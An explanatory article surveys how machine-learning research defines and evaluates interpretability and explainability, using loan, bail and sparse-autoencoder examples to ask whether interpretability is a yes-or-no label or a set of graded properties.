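# Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning: Yes-or-No Label or Several Separate Properties

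## What do interpretability, explainability and explanation mean in machine learning?

Interpretability and explainability usually refer to how well people can understand how a machine-learning system works, how it behaves, or why it gave a particular result. Researchers call the field that studies them interpretable machine learning or explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). The field grew in the 2010s with the rise of deep neural networks, because these predict well but use so many learned numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it. Developers want to understand such systems to find faults in them. Regulators and the people the systems make decisions about want to know whether a decision was fair.

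Researchers often call a model "interpretable" as if this were a yes-or-no property, and support the claim with a few examples that look right. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, object that papers often present interpretability as a "subjectively validated binary property". That phrase combines several claims, and separating them requires defining some terms.

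### One refused loan

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a paper on how explanations come about, opens with a loan applicant whom an automated credit-scoring system turns down. The trained system is the model, f in the notation of Nauta and colleagues. The applicant's details (income, debts, age and any guarantor) are the input, x, and the refusal is the output, f(x). The applicant wants to know why she was refused. Under Nauta and colleagues' definition, what the lender shows her in reply is an explanation if it presents aspects of the model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms".

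The definition names reasoning, functioning and behaviour because explanations can be about different things. An account of how the model got from a loan applicant's figures to a refusal concerns its reasoning. A description of its internal structure, such as what one layer of a network represents, concerns its functioning. Someone can also describe its behaviour without looking inside the model, by feeding in thousands of invented applicants and recording which ones get a loan.

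Explanations also differ in scope. "Your debts are too high for your income" is a local explanation because it explains a single output. It is written e(f(x)), where e is the method that produces explanations. A chart of how the model treats debt across all applicants is a global explanation, e(f). The applicant mostly needs a local explanation, but an auditor who suspects that the lender disadvantages some group needs a global one, because a single refusal hardly reveals a pattern. Most of the methods that Nauta and colleagues surveyed explain single predictions.

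Suppose now that the lender's whole model is one rule: approve anyone with a guarantor, and approve anyone else whose income is at least £40,000 and whose debts come to less than 30% of it. An applicant can read this and work out her own result. Such a model is inherently interpretable, meaning that the lender offers the model itself as the explanation (e = f, in the same notation). Linear models are another stock example. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the general form

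y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

in which each coefficient k shows how strongly, and in which direction, one input feature moves the output. They add that when features are correlated, as income and mortgage size tend to be, the coefficients no longer tell a reader enough about what each feature contributes. So even the textbook case of a readable model has conditions attached.

If the lender uses a large neural network instead, it needs a separate procedure to examine the network after training. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. One common type, feature attribution, scores each input feature by its importance to the output. Another is the surrogate, a small readable model that an analyst fits to the network's outputs rather than to real repayment records. A post-hoc explanation approximates the model, so it can be wrong even where the model is right. The computer scientist Cynthia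 Rudin starts from this problem when she argues for inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention mechanisms, the components of a language model that weight the words of a text. Some researchers had considered these inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

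### Two words without a settled usage

Nauta and colleagues treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms because they found no consensus on the difference and did not want to exclude work from their survey for using the other word. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the two words as synonyms. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a difference but use the words interchangeably, "as is commonly practiced in the literature".

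Others firmly distinguish interpretability from explainability. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper co-written by Rudin, describes an interpretable model as a glass box, meaning that its designers specify the decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to handle. The paper uses "explainability" for post-hoc methods. Yet its literature search had to include the term "interpretability", because researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who analyse the internal computations of networks after training, use that word for post-hoc work.

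Other papers from 2026 define the terms differently. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to map that understanding onto existing scientific knowledge. Both can be built in or post-hoc. Under these definitions, a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because one has to understand some part of it before connecting it to physics. Under the definitions of Moshkovitz and colleagues, a neural network with a post-hoc explanation is explainable but not interpretable, and such models are common. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, say that interpretability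 gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the mechanics of the model. An engineer who traces which parts of the credit network respond to debt is therefore working on interpretability according to Gambhir and colleagues, but on explainability according to Vonderhaar and colleagues.

Zhong sorts earlier authors into those who think explainability presupposes interpretability, those who think the reverse, and those who see no difference, and then proposes yet another pair of definitions. Most papers avoid the problem by defining nothing. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model go through 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation was meant to achieve. (The figure is rough. The language model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a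 sample of 25.)

These differences in terminology make it harder to read across the field, but they are separate from the dispute over yes-or-no labels. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, and Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish them, but both groups want researchers to state exactly which properties an explanation has and to evaluate each with a suitable method. Even if researchers replaced every "interpretable" in the literature with "explainable", they would still have to ask whether a model can be more or less explainable.

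### Three choices in one phrase

"Binary" means that a model either has the property or lacks it. "Property", in the singular, means that there is only one. "Subjectively validated" means that somebody looked at the model or its explanations and was satisfied. The 2026 paper *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* is an example of this usage. It describes the final component of its method, a decision tree, as interpretable, and leaves assessing the quality of the other components' justifications to future work. Nauta and colleagues reject all three ideas. They propose twelve properties, the Co-12 list, and want a set of metrics that show to what extent an explanation satisfies each one.

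The three parts can vary separately. Someone can give a yes-or-no answer based on a test, or report a number based only on an impression.

Abductive explanations are the clearest case of a yes-or-no standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of an individual's features that is enough to guarantee the model's decision. Suppose the lender's rule above is applied to an applicant aged 34 with an income of £31,000, debts at 45% of income and no guarantor. If her income and lack of a guarantor are fixed, the rule refuses her whatever her other features are. If either of those two facts can also vary, some combination of values would get her the loan, so the pair is an abductive explanation. Her income alone is not one, because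 she could get the loan with a guarantor. The pair plus her age is not one either, because her age is redundant. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how a program can check this by encoding the model as a logical formula and determining whether the fixed facts entail the output. Her debts and lack of a guarantor also form an abductive explanation of the same refusal, and the standard doesn't determine which of the two she would prefer to be given.

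In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) offer an Explanation Goodness Checklist of seven yes-or-no items. The checklist covers several binary properties, each decided by human judgement, although they ask for judges who did not build the system. They also provide a separate scale for satisfaction, a graded but still subjective property that they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system.

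In insurance, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, start from several requirements and end with one verdict. Experts in a field fix the requirements beforehand, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets every one. For insurance pricing they adopt six, some of which they class as practical needs of the trade:

- an exact description of how each single factor affects the price
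- a clear account of which factors interact, and how
- a ranking of the factors by importance
- sparsity, meaning that the model includes only factors that matter
- monotonicity, so that, for instance, a worse claims record generally raises the premium
- smoothness, so that the price does not jump about as a factor changes

Laub and colleagues' definition classes a model as either interpretable or not, but its criteria are not all yes-or-no. Their training procedure guarantees monotonicity but only encourages smoothness, through a penalty that competes with accuracy, so smoothness is a matter of degree. They leave the modeller to judge how many factors to keep. This mix of criteria may be unavoidable once a standard has to work in practice.

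A formal definition can even lead its own authors from yes-or-no to degrees. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model m interpretable for a particular user if and only if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

where h is the user's own way of reasoning and τ translates the model's variables into the user's terms. A loan officer can run the model on an applicant and put the result into words, or put the applicant's data into words and reach a conclusion herself. If the two routes agree for every possible applicant, the model is interpretable for her. The same paper then points out that they might agree only for some applicants, say those with a salary and not the self-employed. It calls the model partially interpretable in that case and concludes that interpretability is a spectrum. Checking the definition directly is hopeless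 for all but tiny models: with 100 yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. So the definition sets a precise test that nobody can carry out in full without further assumptions about the model.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, builds both readings into one formula. It sets three conditions that a model must meet for a user with limited time and a fixed vocabulary. Each concept, such as "high debt", must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user; those concepts alone must determine the output; and the model must combine them in ways simple enough for the user to reason through. Each condition becomes a constraint of the form q(z) ≤ 0, where z is the model's representation of an input. A model either meets the constraint or fails it, and if it fails, the value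 of q measures by how much. An evaluator can report either whether the model passes or the value of q.

Two properties need separate names because authors often confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg call them faithfulness and plausibility, and they appear in the Co-12 list as correctness and coherence.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. A letter that attributes the refusal to the applicant's debts is unfaithful if the model relied on her postcode instead.

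*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it fits what they already believe. Most readers would find the letter about debts plausible in either case, because they expect a lender to care about debts.

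## How often do papers treat interpretability as a yes-or-no label?

Nobody has counted the papers that treat interpretability as simply present or absent. Researchers have instead counted how many papers on explanations include a test, and what kind of test they use. Those counts, and a complaint that goes back to at least 2016, are the main evidence that the yes-or-no label is common.

### By type, by assertion, by picture

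A researcher can call a model interpretable because of its type, because its explanations look good, or without giving a reason.

Model type is the most respectable of these grounds. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A researcher claims that a class of models is interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, and then presents an algorithm that searches for the best model in that class. A lender working this way would choose decision trees, train the most accurate tree it could and report the accuracy. The lender would consider interpretability only when choosing trees, and no later result could count against the claim that the model is interpretable.

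A single yes-or-no label for a class of models hides large differences between them. A decision tree for credit decisions gets the same "yes" whether it has five branches and fits on a page or has five thousand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that relies on few prototypes (typical examples against which it compares new cases).

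Lipton wrote that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", without further explanation, though he didn't count them. He thought this could mean either that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or that the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, since authors wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons and used the word for different properties of models. He argued that anyone who claims interpretability should first settle on a specific definition. If the claim is that people can see how the model works, the author can show this directly. An author who offers post-hoc explanations should state what they are for and give evidence that they achieve it.

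A year later, Lipton (2017) added in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that the "proof" of interpretability is sometimes only an appealing visualization. Nauta and colleagues call this practice anecdotal evidence, and experiments have since shown that a convincing picture may reveal little about the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also found that most evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it", but they criticized it less harshly. Explanations are meant for people, so they thought that looking sensible to people (face validity) was a fair first test. They objected to stopping there, because with face validity alone, a researcher can't compare two methods or tell whether a result will carry over to another application.

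### Counting the tests

The most careful count is the survey by Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 606 matches. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and the like, 494 remained, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. The figures on evaluation practice cover the 312 papers that introduced a new method. They read only the main text of each paper, so they would have missed a test that appeared only in an appendix.

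Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some form of quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study (the last two groups could overlap). Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, about 16 papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the explanations.

The 33% figure comes closest to measuring the "subjectively validated" part of Nauta and colleagues' claim. Another of their figures is relevant to the idea that interpretability is a single property. Of the roughly 180 papers that measured something, 73 measured exactly one of the twelve Co-12 properties, often plausibility. A paper that reports only a plausibility score gives a number instead of a label, but it still hasn't tested faithfulness.

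Evaluation practice was improving during those years. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, in which only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. They caution that their choice of conferences may explain part of the difference between the two reviews.

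In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which found formal definitions in only 11% of 617 papers, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims, without judging whether the claims were sound. By its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study, while 77% proposed a new method. About half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, where it is most tempting to label a model interpretable because of its type. The researchers checked the accuracy of only about one answer per question, which is too few to show how accurate any single percentage is.

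User studies fell from 22% of papers in the earlier survey to 11% in the later one, but the two surveys aren't directly comparable. Moshkovitz and colleagues took their main sample from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. When they applied the same questions to 2025 papers from CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), 19% and 20% claimed a user study. Both conferences were among the twelve that Nauta and colleagues covered. The extra samples were small, but they suggest that the choice of conferences could account for most of the apparent fall. The percentages also have different bases, because Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. The similar figures of 58% and 56% don't show that practice stood still either, because a plausibility score counts as quantitative evaluation but not as a test of faithfulness.

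A third survey gives a far lower figure. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mention testing with people. Of these, 128 included some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of all the papers found.

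That figure is better treated as a lower bound. The readers never saw papers whose abstracts didn't mention their human studies. The published search terms also pair "user" and "human" with words such as "experiment", "test" and "interview" but not with "study", so the filter could miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

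Suh and colleagues' observations about the papers they read are more useful here than the percentage. Some authors skipped human tests on the ground that their method was explainable by design. Others implied that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language. Many who did involve people either asked them "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or had them choose between the new method and a plainly worse one. These observations are the closest the surveys come to showing the yes-or-no label in use, but Suh and colleagues don't say how many papers did these things. Nauta and colleagues also report, without a number, that some authors left out measurements because they considered their architecture inherently interpretable.

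The surveys establish that a large minority of papers offer explanations without testing them systematically. A missing test is only indirect and fairly weak evidence that a paper's authors hold a yes-or-no view. A researcher may think that interpretability comes in degrees and still leave out a user study because it is slow and expensive, which is Moshkovitz and colleagues' own guess about why such studies are rare. Testing doesn't rule out a yes-or-no view either, since Laub and colleagues test insurance models against several explicit requirements and still end with a single verdict.

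### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people who use explanations how they had checked those explanations in a recent project. Of 43 respondents, nine had used only inherently interpretable models. The main results cover the other 34, most of whom were academics. They could give more than one answer.

| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Share of the 34 |
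|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 8.8% |

The question was about correctness, but the most common check tests plausibility. The 14.7% of respondents who trusted explanations that matched their expectations also judged plausibility instead of correctness, without consulting an expert. Many respondents seem to have been aware of a problem, because 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

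None of the nine respondents who used only inherently interpretable models reported a quantitative metric, and some answered that the model was interpretable anyway. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard this as consistent with the nature of such models. If the model is its own explanation, no separate account can misdescribe it. That addresses faithfulness but leaves open whether anyone can follow the model, which was Lipton's worry about large trees. The answers illustrate habits, but the samples are too small to show how common those habits are, since a single respondent among the 34 accounts for about three percentage points.

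### Interpretable features in language models

Researchers who study language models also use the label today. The largest group of papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 31%, concerned concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce the activity of one layer of a language model while using only a few of its own units at a time. Researchers hope that people will be able to interpret the individual units, called features, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For instance, one feature might respond to mentions of coffee and little else.

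*DECODE* (2026) describes this as the most widely adopted framework for splitting a language model's internals into interpretable units. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines the claim, from two papers by the AI company Anthropic, that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features". The claim uses "interpretable" as a yes-or-no label, but the ratings behind such claims may be labels or scores, depending on who rates the features and how.

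Human raters have mostly given labels. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters saw features in random order and marked each as interpretable with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The paper notes that there is no consensus on how to measure the degree to which a feature is interpretable. The five raters in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) had the same three options but answered a narrower question, whether a feature was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds to one thing. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the paper's authors inspected 30 features from each autoencoder. They looked at the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly, among other information, and decided whether its behaviour had a clear explanation. The paper reports the percentage of features that did. The raters say that they set a high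 bar, and they warn that they might read one meaning into a feature that has several, or miss an abstract pattern that is hard to spot.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, while features that the researchers had traced as contributing to one task averaged 81.5. Whether a feature that scores 52.8 counts as "interpretable" depends on the chosen cutoff.

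Automated rating starts from a score. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the feature will respond to other texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) calls one version of this simulation. In that version, the scorer predicts the feature's activity on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

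*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a simpler test with eight passages, four that activate the feature and four that don't. If r⁺ is the share of active passages that the description fits and r⁻ the share of inactive passages that it correctly rules out, the feature's score is

I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

and I is 0 if both shares are 0. A description that fits three of the active passages and rules out two of the inactive ones has r⁺ = 0.75 and r⁻ = 0.5, so it scores 0.6. The description "English text" might fit all eight passages, and it would score 0 because it rules out nothing. The researchers average this over 1,000 features and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

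These scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. They have weaknesses. For example, on one large set of stored ratings, Chen found a rule that doesn't use the description but outscores the language models. Agreement with people also depends on whether one compares individual predictions or scores. When three annotators repeated the rating for 30 features in *C²R* (2026), the language model matched their individual predictions 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.74.

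Researchers can also turn the results of a prediction test back into a yes-or-no label. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares three kinds of sparse autoencoder by having a language model judge 1,000 features from each, and reports an "interpretable rate" of 19.2%, 20.1% and 21.3%. The rates are about equal, but a reader can't tell from them whether the roughly four in five features that failed did so narrowly or made no sense at all.

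*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both a graded score and a yes-or-no result for the same features. Two language models, which weren't told which autoencoder a feature came from, rated its coherence from 1 to 5 and either named the concept it stood for or left the name blank. The most compressed autoencoder scored about 0.8 points lower on coherence than the standard one. Its features still received a concept name in 84% of cases, compared with 100% for the standard autoencoder, and the researchers conclude that the compressed autoencoder's features remain meaningful.

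## What can be said for a yes-or-no definition?

Interpretability may have a definite boundary even if researchers use the yes-or-no label carelessly. The best argument for such a boundary is that it can provide a guarantee. Someone who knows that an account of a model holds for every input can rely on it for the next one, whereas an account that holds only for most inputs may fail there.

### When the model is its own explanation

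In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box. A black box is a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for anyone to understand. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and she concludes that nobody can trust them.

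A lender could find the tenth of applicants on whom the two models disagree by running both models on everyone, but two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in her data, so a surrogate could make nearly the same predictions from race and misrepresent how the original model works.

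A model that is its own explanation can't fail in this way. Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- males aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

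and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, the list and COMPAS have similar error rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin points out that typing errors in them have sometimes decided bail. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

She therefore considers a legal rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A regulator enforcing this rule would have to decide whether each model counts as interpretable. That is a good practical reason to want a yes-or-no criterion, although a regulator could also get one by setting a threshold on a scale.

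The rule would achieve little if accurate interpretable models were rare. Rudin suspects that they are common, because a finite dataset often leaves many different models about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO offers some support. FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and one from a team that included her won a prize.

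Rudin's reference to a "chasm" between explaining black boxes and using interpretable models suggests that she thinks of interpretability as binary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) draws the same contrast when it recommends that high-stakes decisions use an interpretable model as accurate as the black box. But Rudin also says that no all-purpose definition is possible, because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. She describes "a spectrum" from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output must rise with one variable. She also notes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so publication alone can change a model's category.

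Her method for learning rule lists treats size as a quantity, too. It chooses the model f that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size(f)

where λ sets the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The formula doesn't specify a size at which a list stops being interpretable.

The yes-or-no question in Rudin's argument is whether the explanation and the model are the same thing. If they are, the explanation is faithful, but that doesn't resolve Lipton's worry about large trees. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the work needed to reach one prediction. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten questions to decide an application, so a loan officer could easily trace a single refusal and still be unable to describe the lender's policy. A single yes-or-no label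 for the tree couldn't convey both facts.

A defender of the label can reply, citing Lipton, that human capacity is limited, so people can disagree about what counts as a manageable model only within a few orders of magnitude. A three-rule list is clearly manageable and a network with billions of weights clearly isn't, even if nobody can name the exact size at which a tree becomes unreadable.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, matters more for partly readable models. They want such models to face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc methods. The three-rule list passes trivially because it is the whole computation. Rudin describes a harder case, a bird-recognition network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as a sparrow's head, and classifies the bird by a weighted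 sum of the similarities. Rudin stresses that these comparisons are the network's actual computations. But the network has also learned what counts as similar, and a person who sees two heads paired can't tell whether colour or outline made them match.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also depends on defining them as copies of the model. An abductive explanation, such as the applicant's income and lack of a guarantor in the earlier example, is exactly right about why her application is refused under the rule. It isn't a copy of the rule, since the lender still needs the rule to decide other applications.

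### Agreement on every input

Barbiero and colleagues' definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* doesn't depend on the type of model. It requires a user's own reasoning to match the model's translated output on every input.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. In the translation, x₁ = 1 means "has a guarantor", x₂ = 1 means "meets the income and debt limits", and an output of 1 means "approve". Officer A approves anyone who has a guarantor or meets the limits. Officer B ignores guarantors and approves only people who meet the limits.

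| Guarantor (x₁) | Meets limits (x₂) | Model's output, translated | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |

The model is interpretable for officer A, who agrees with it in every row, but not for officer B. This is a much better yes-or-no test than an impression because nobody has to say whether the model feels clear. It also shows why post-hoc explanations need more checking. Barbiero and colleagues point out that if a lender explains the model through a surrogate, the surrogate must agree with the model and the officer with the surrogate.

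Partial cases like Officer B led them to call interpretability a spectrum, but her degree of agreement depends on whether we count rows or applicants. She agrees in three of the four rows, but if only 2% of real applicants have a guarantor and miss the limits, she predicts 98% of decisions correctly.

Someone who prefers a strict standard could answer that near-perfect agreement with the model is still not agreement. If the test data included no one who has a guarantor but misses the limits, officer B would appear to agree with the model perfectly. Only a complete check rules this out, and with 100 yes-or-no inputs, a computer checking a billion rows per second would need about 40 trillion years to check all 2¹⁰⁰.

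Barbiero and colleagues make the check manageable by replacing the inputs with a smaller set of concepts. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the output, 1,024 rows are enough. This requires a translation that applies each concept to the same objects for the model and the user. It also requires that, once the concepts C are known, no other input feature Xⱼ carries further information about the output Y:

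I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. But their definition of a suitable set of concepts requires only that the set approximately preserve the relevant information. If some information is lost, the smaller table is no longer guaranteed to agree on every input, and one must decide how much loss is acceptable.

The definition also leaves the word "interpretable" with almost no meaning on its own because, as Barbiero and colleagues note, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. A yes-or-no answer means something only once someone has specified both. Even then, the user's agreement with the model may not show that the translation is right. In the example, the translation could swap the meanings of x₁ and x₂, so that officer A confused guarantors with income, and she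 would still agree with the model in all four rows because the rule treats the two inputs alike. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and say that choosing the right translation takes additional information.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) instead requires that the user be able to build a mental model whose predictions match the translated outputs. Officer B could then learn the lender's rule and still disagree with it. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by understanding, but whether a user can build such a model may depend on how much time she has.

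*The Standard Interpretable Model* includes that limit among its three conditions, which earlier came up as constraints that give either a pass or a measure of failure. For example, suppose that a user can reason only about straight-line effects. If f(c) is the output for a concept value c, the test is whether

f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every step δ. A straight line passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the right-hand side comes to c² + δ², and the size of the failure is δ².

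The condition that shared concepts alone determine the output shows an advantage of the yes-or-no reading. The corresponding constraint measures how far the output changes in directions that the concepts don't cover. Suppose that the only concept, debt, depends on one internal variable, z₁. The output rises by 3 for each unit of z₁ and by 4 for each unit of another variable, z₂. The measure of failure is then

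1 − 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.64

If an engineer measures z₂ in units half as large, the output rises by only 2 per unit and the result falls to about 0.31, although the model behaves as before. A result of zero stays zero in any units, so in this case the pass mark is better defined than the degree of failure.

A yes-or-no verdict still doesn't show which condition a model fails. For example, a lender's score might rise in a straight line with debt for every applicant, but more steeply in some postcodes. The model would meet the condition that its reasoning be simple but fail the condition that debt alone determine the output. The verdict also depends on who the user is. Barbiero and colleagues compare changing the assumptions about the user to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry.

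They call their conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under certain changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that defining interpretability this way leaves unclear how breaking a symmetry leads to concrete failures in existing methods. This objection applies equally to the graded and yes-or-no readings, since a lender cannot learn what will go wrong from either a "fail" or a score of 0.64. The paper also objects that researchers who look only for structure that suits people may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour.

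### Questions a computer can answer efficiently

For some types of model, an algorithm can answer a question about all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs without checking them one by one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to compare types of model without asking anyone's opinion. For a given question, it calls one class of models more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first.

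They study models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The table puts their questions in terms of a loan.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision? | efficient | efficient | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
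| Does this particular set of facts guarantee the decision? | efficient | efficient | coNP-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many possible applicants would get a loan? | efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The other entries are classes of hard problems. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

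A small linear model shows why the answer depends on the question. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a guarantor, 2 for a good income and 1 for a steady job, then subtracts 3 and approves any total of at least 0. An applicant who has all three totals 4. The guarantor alone is enough for approval, because 4 − 3 = 1. To find the fewest changes that would reverse the decision, a program removes her strongest advantage first. Without the guarantor she totals 0 and still gets the loan, but if she also loses the income she totals −2, so it takes two changes. For both questions, the program only has to rank the facts by weight.

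Counting the successful applicants has no such shortcut. In this example, five of the eight possible combinations get a loan, but with many features and large weights, exact counting is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack within a weight limit. In a decision tree, a program can count them by adding totals from the endpoints up to the top. The smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is harder to find in a tree. An applicant's path through the tree always guarantees her result, but some facts on the path may be unnecessary.

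The results partly support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Trees do better than networks on every question in the table. Linear models do better on every question except counting, where they tie with networks. However, under standard assumptions, a program can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model but not for a network. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall.

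*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes this approach in yes-or-no terms: a model is interpretable if a computer can find an explanation efficiently and uninterpretable if it can't. Barceló and colleagues themselves define only a comparison. By the yes-or-no definition, a decision tree would be interpretable for an applicant who asks how few facts would have to change to reverse the decision, but uninterpretable for one who wants the smallest set of facts that explains her refusal. A linear model would be interpretable for both applicants, but not for an auditor who wants to know how many possible applicants without a guarantor would get a loan. Each model therefore needs a separate label for every question.

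*Local vs. Global Interpretability* also separates questions about a single decision from questions about the whole model. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends the complexity approach to additive models, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends it to combinations of several models.

Even for a single question, these results measure only the computer's work. A program may answer questions about a small tree and a huge one almost instantly, but a person can read only the small one. The results also describe the worst case in each class, so a particular neural network may be easier to analyse than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons depend on the chosen questions, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They leave open the problem of finding a measure that doesn't depend on the choice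 of questions.

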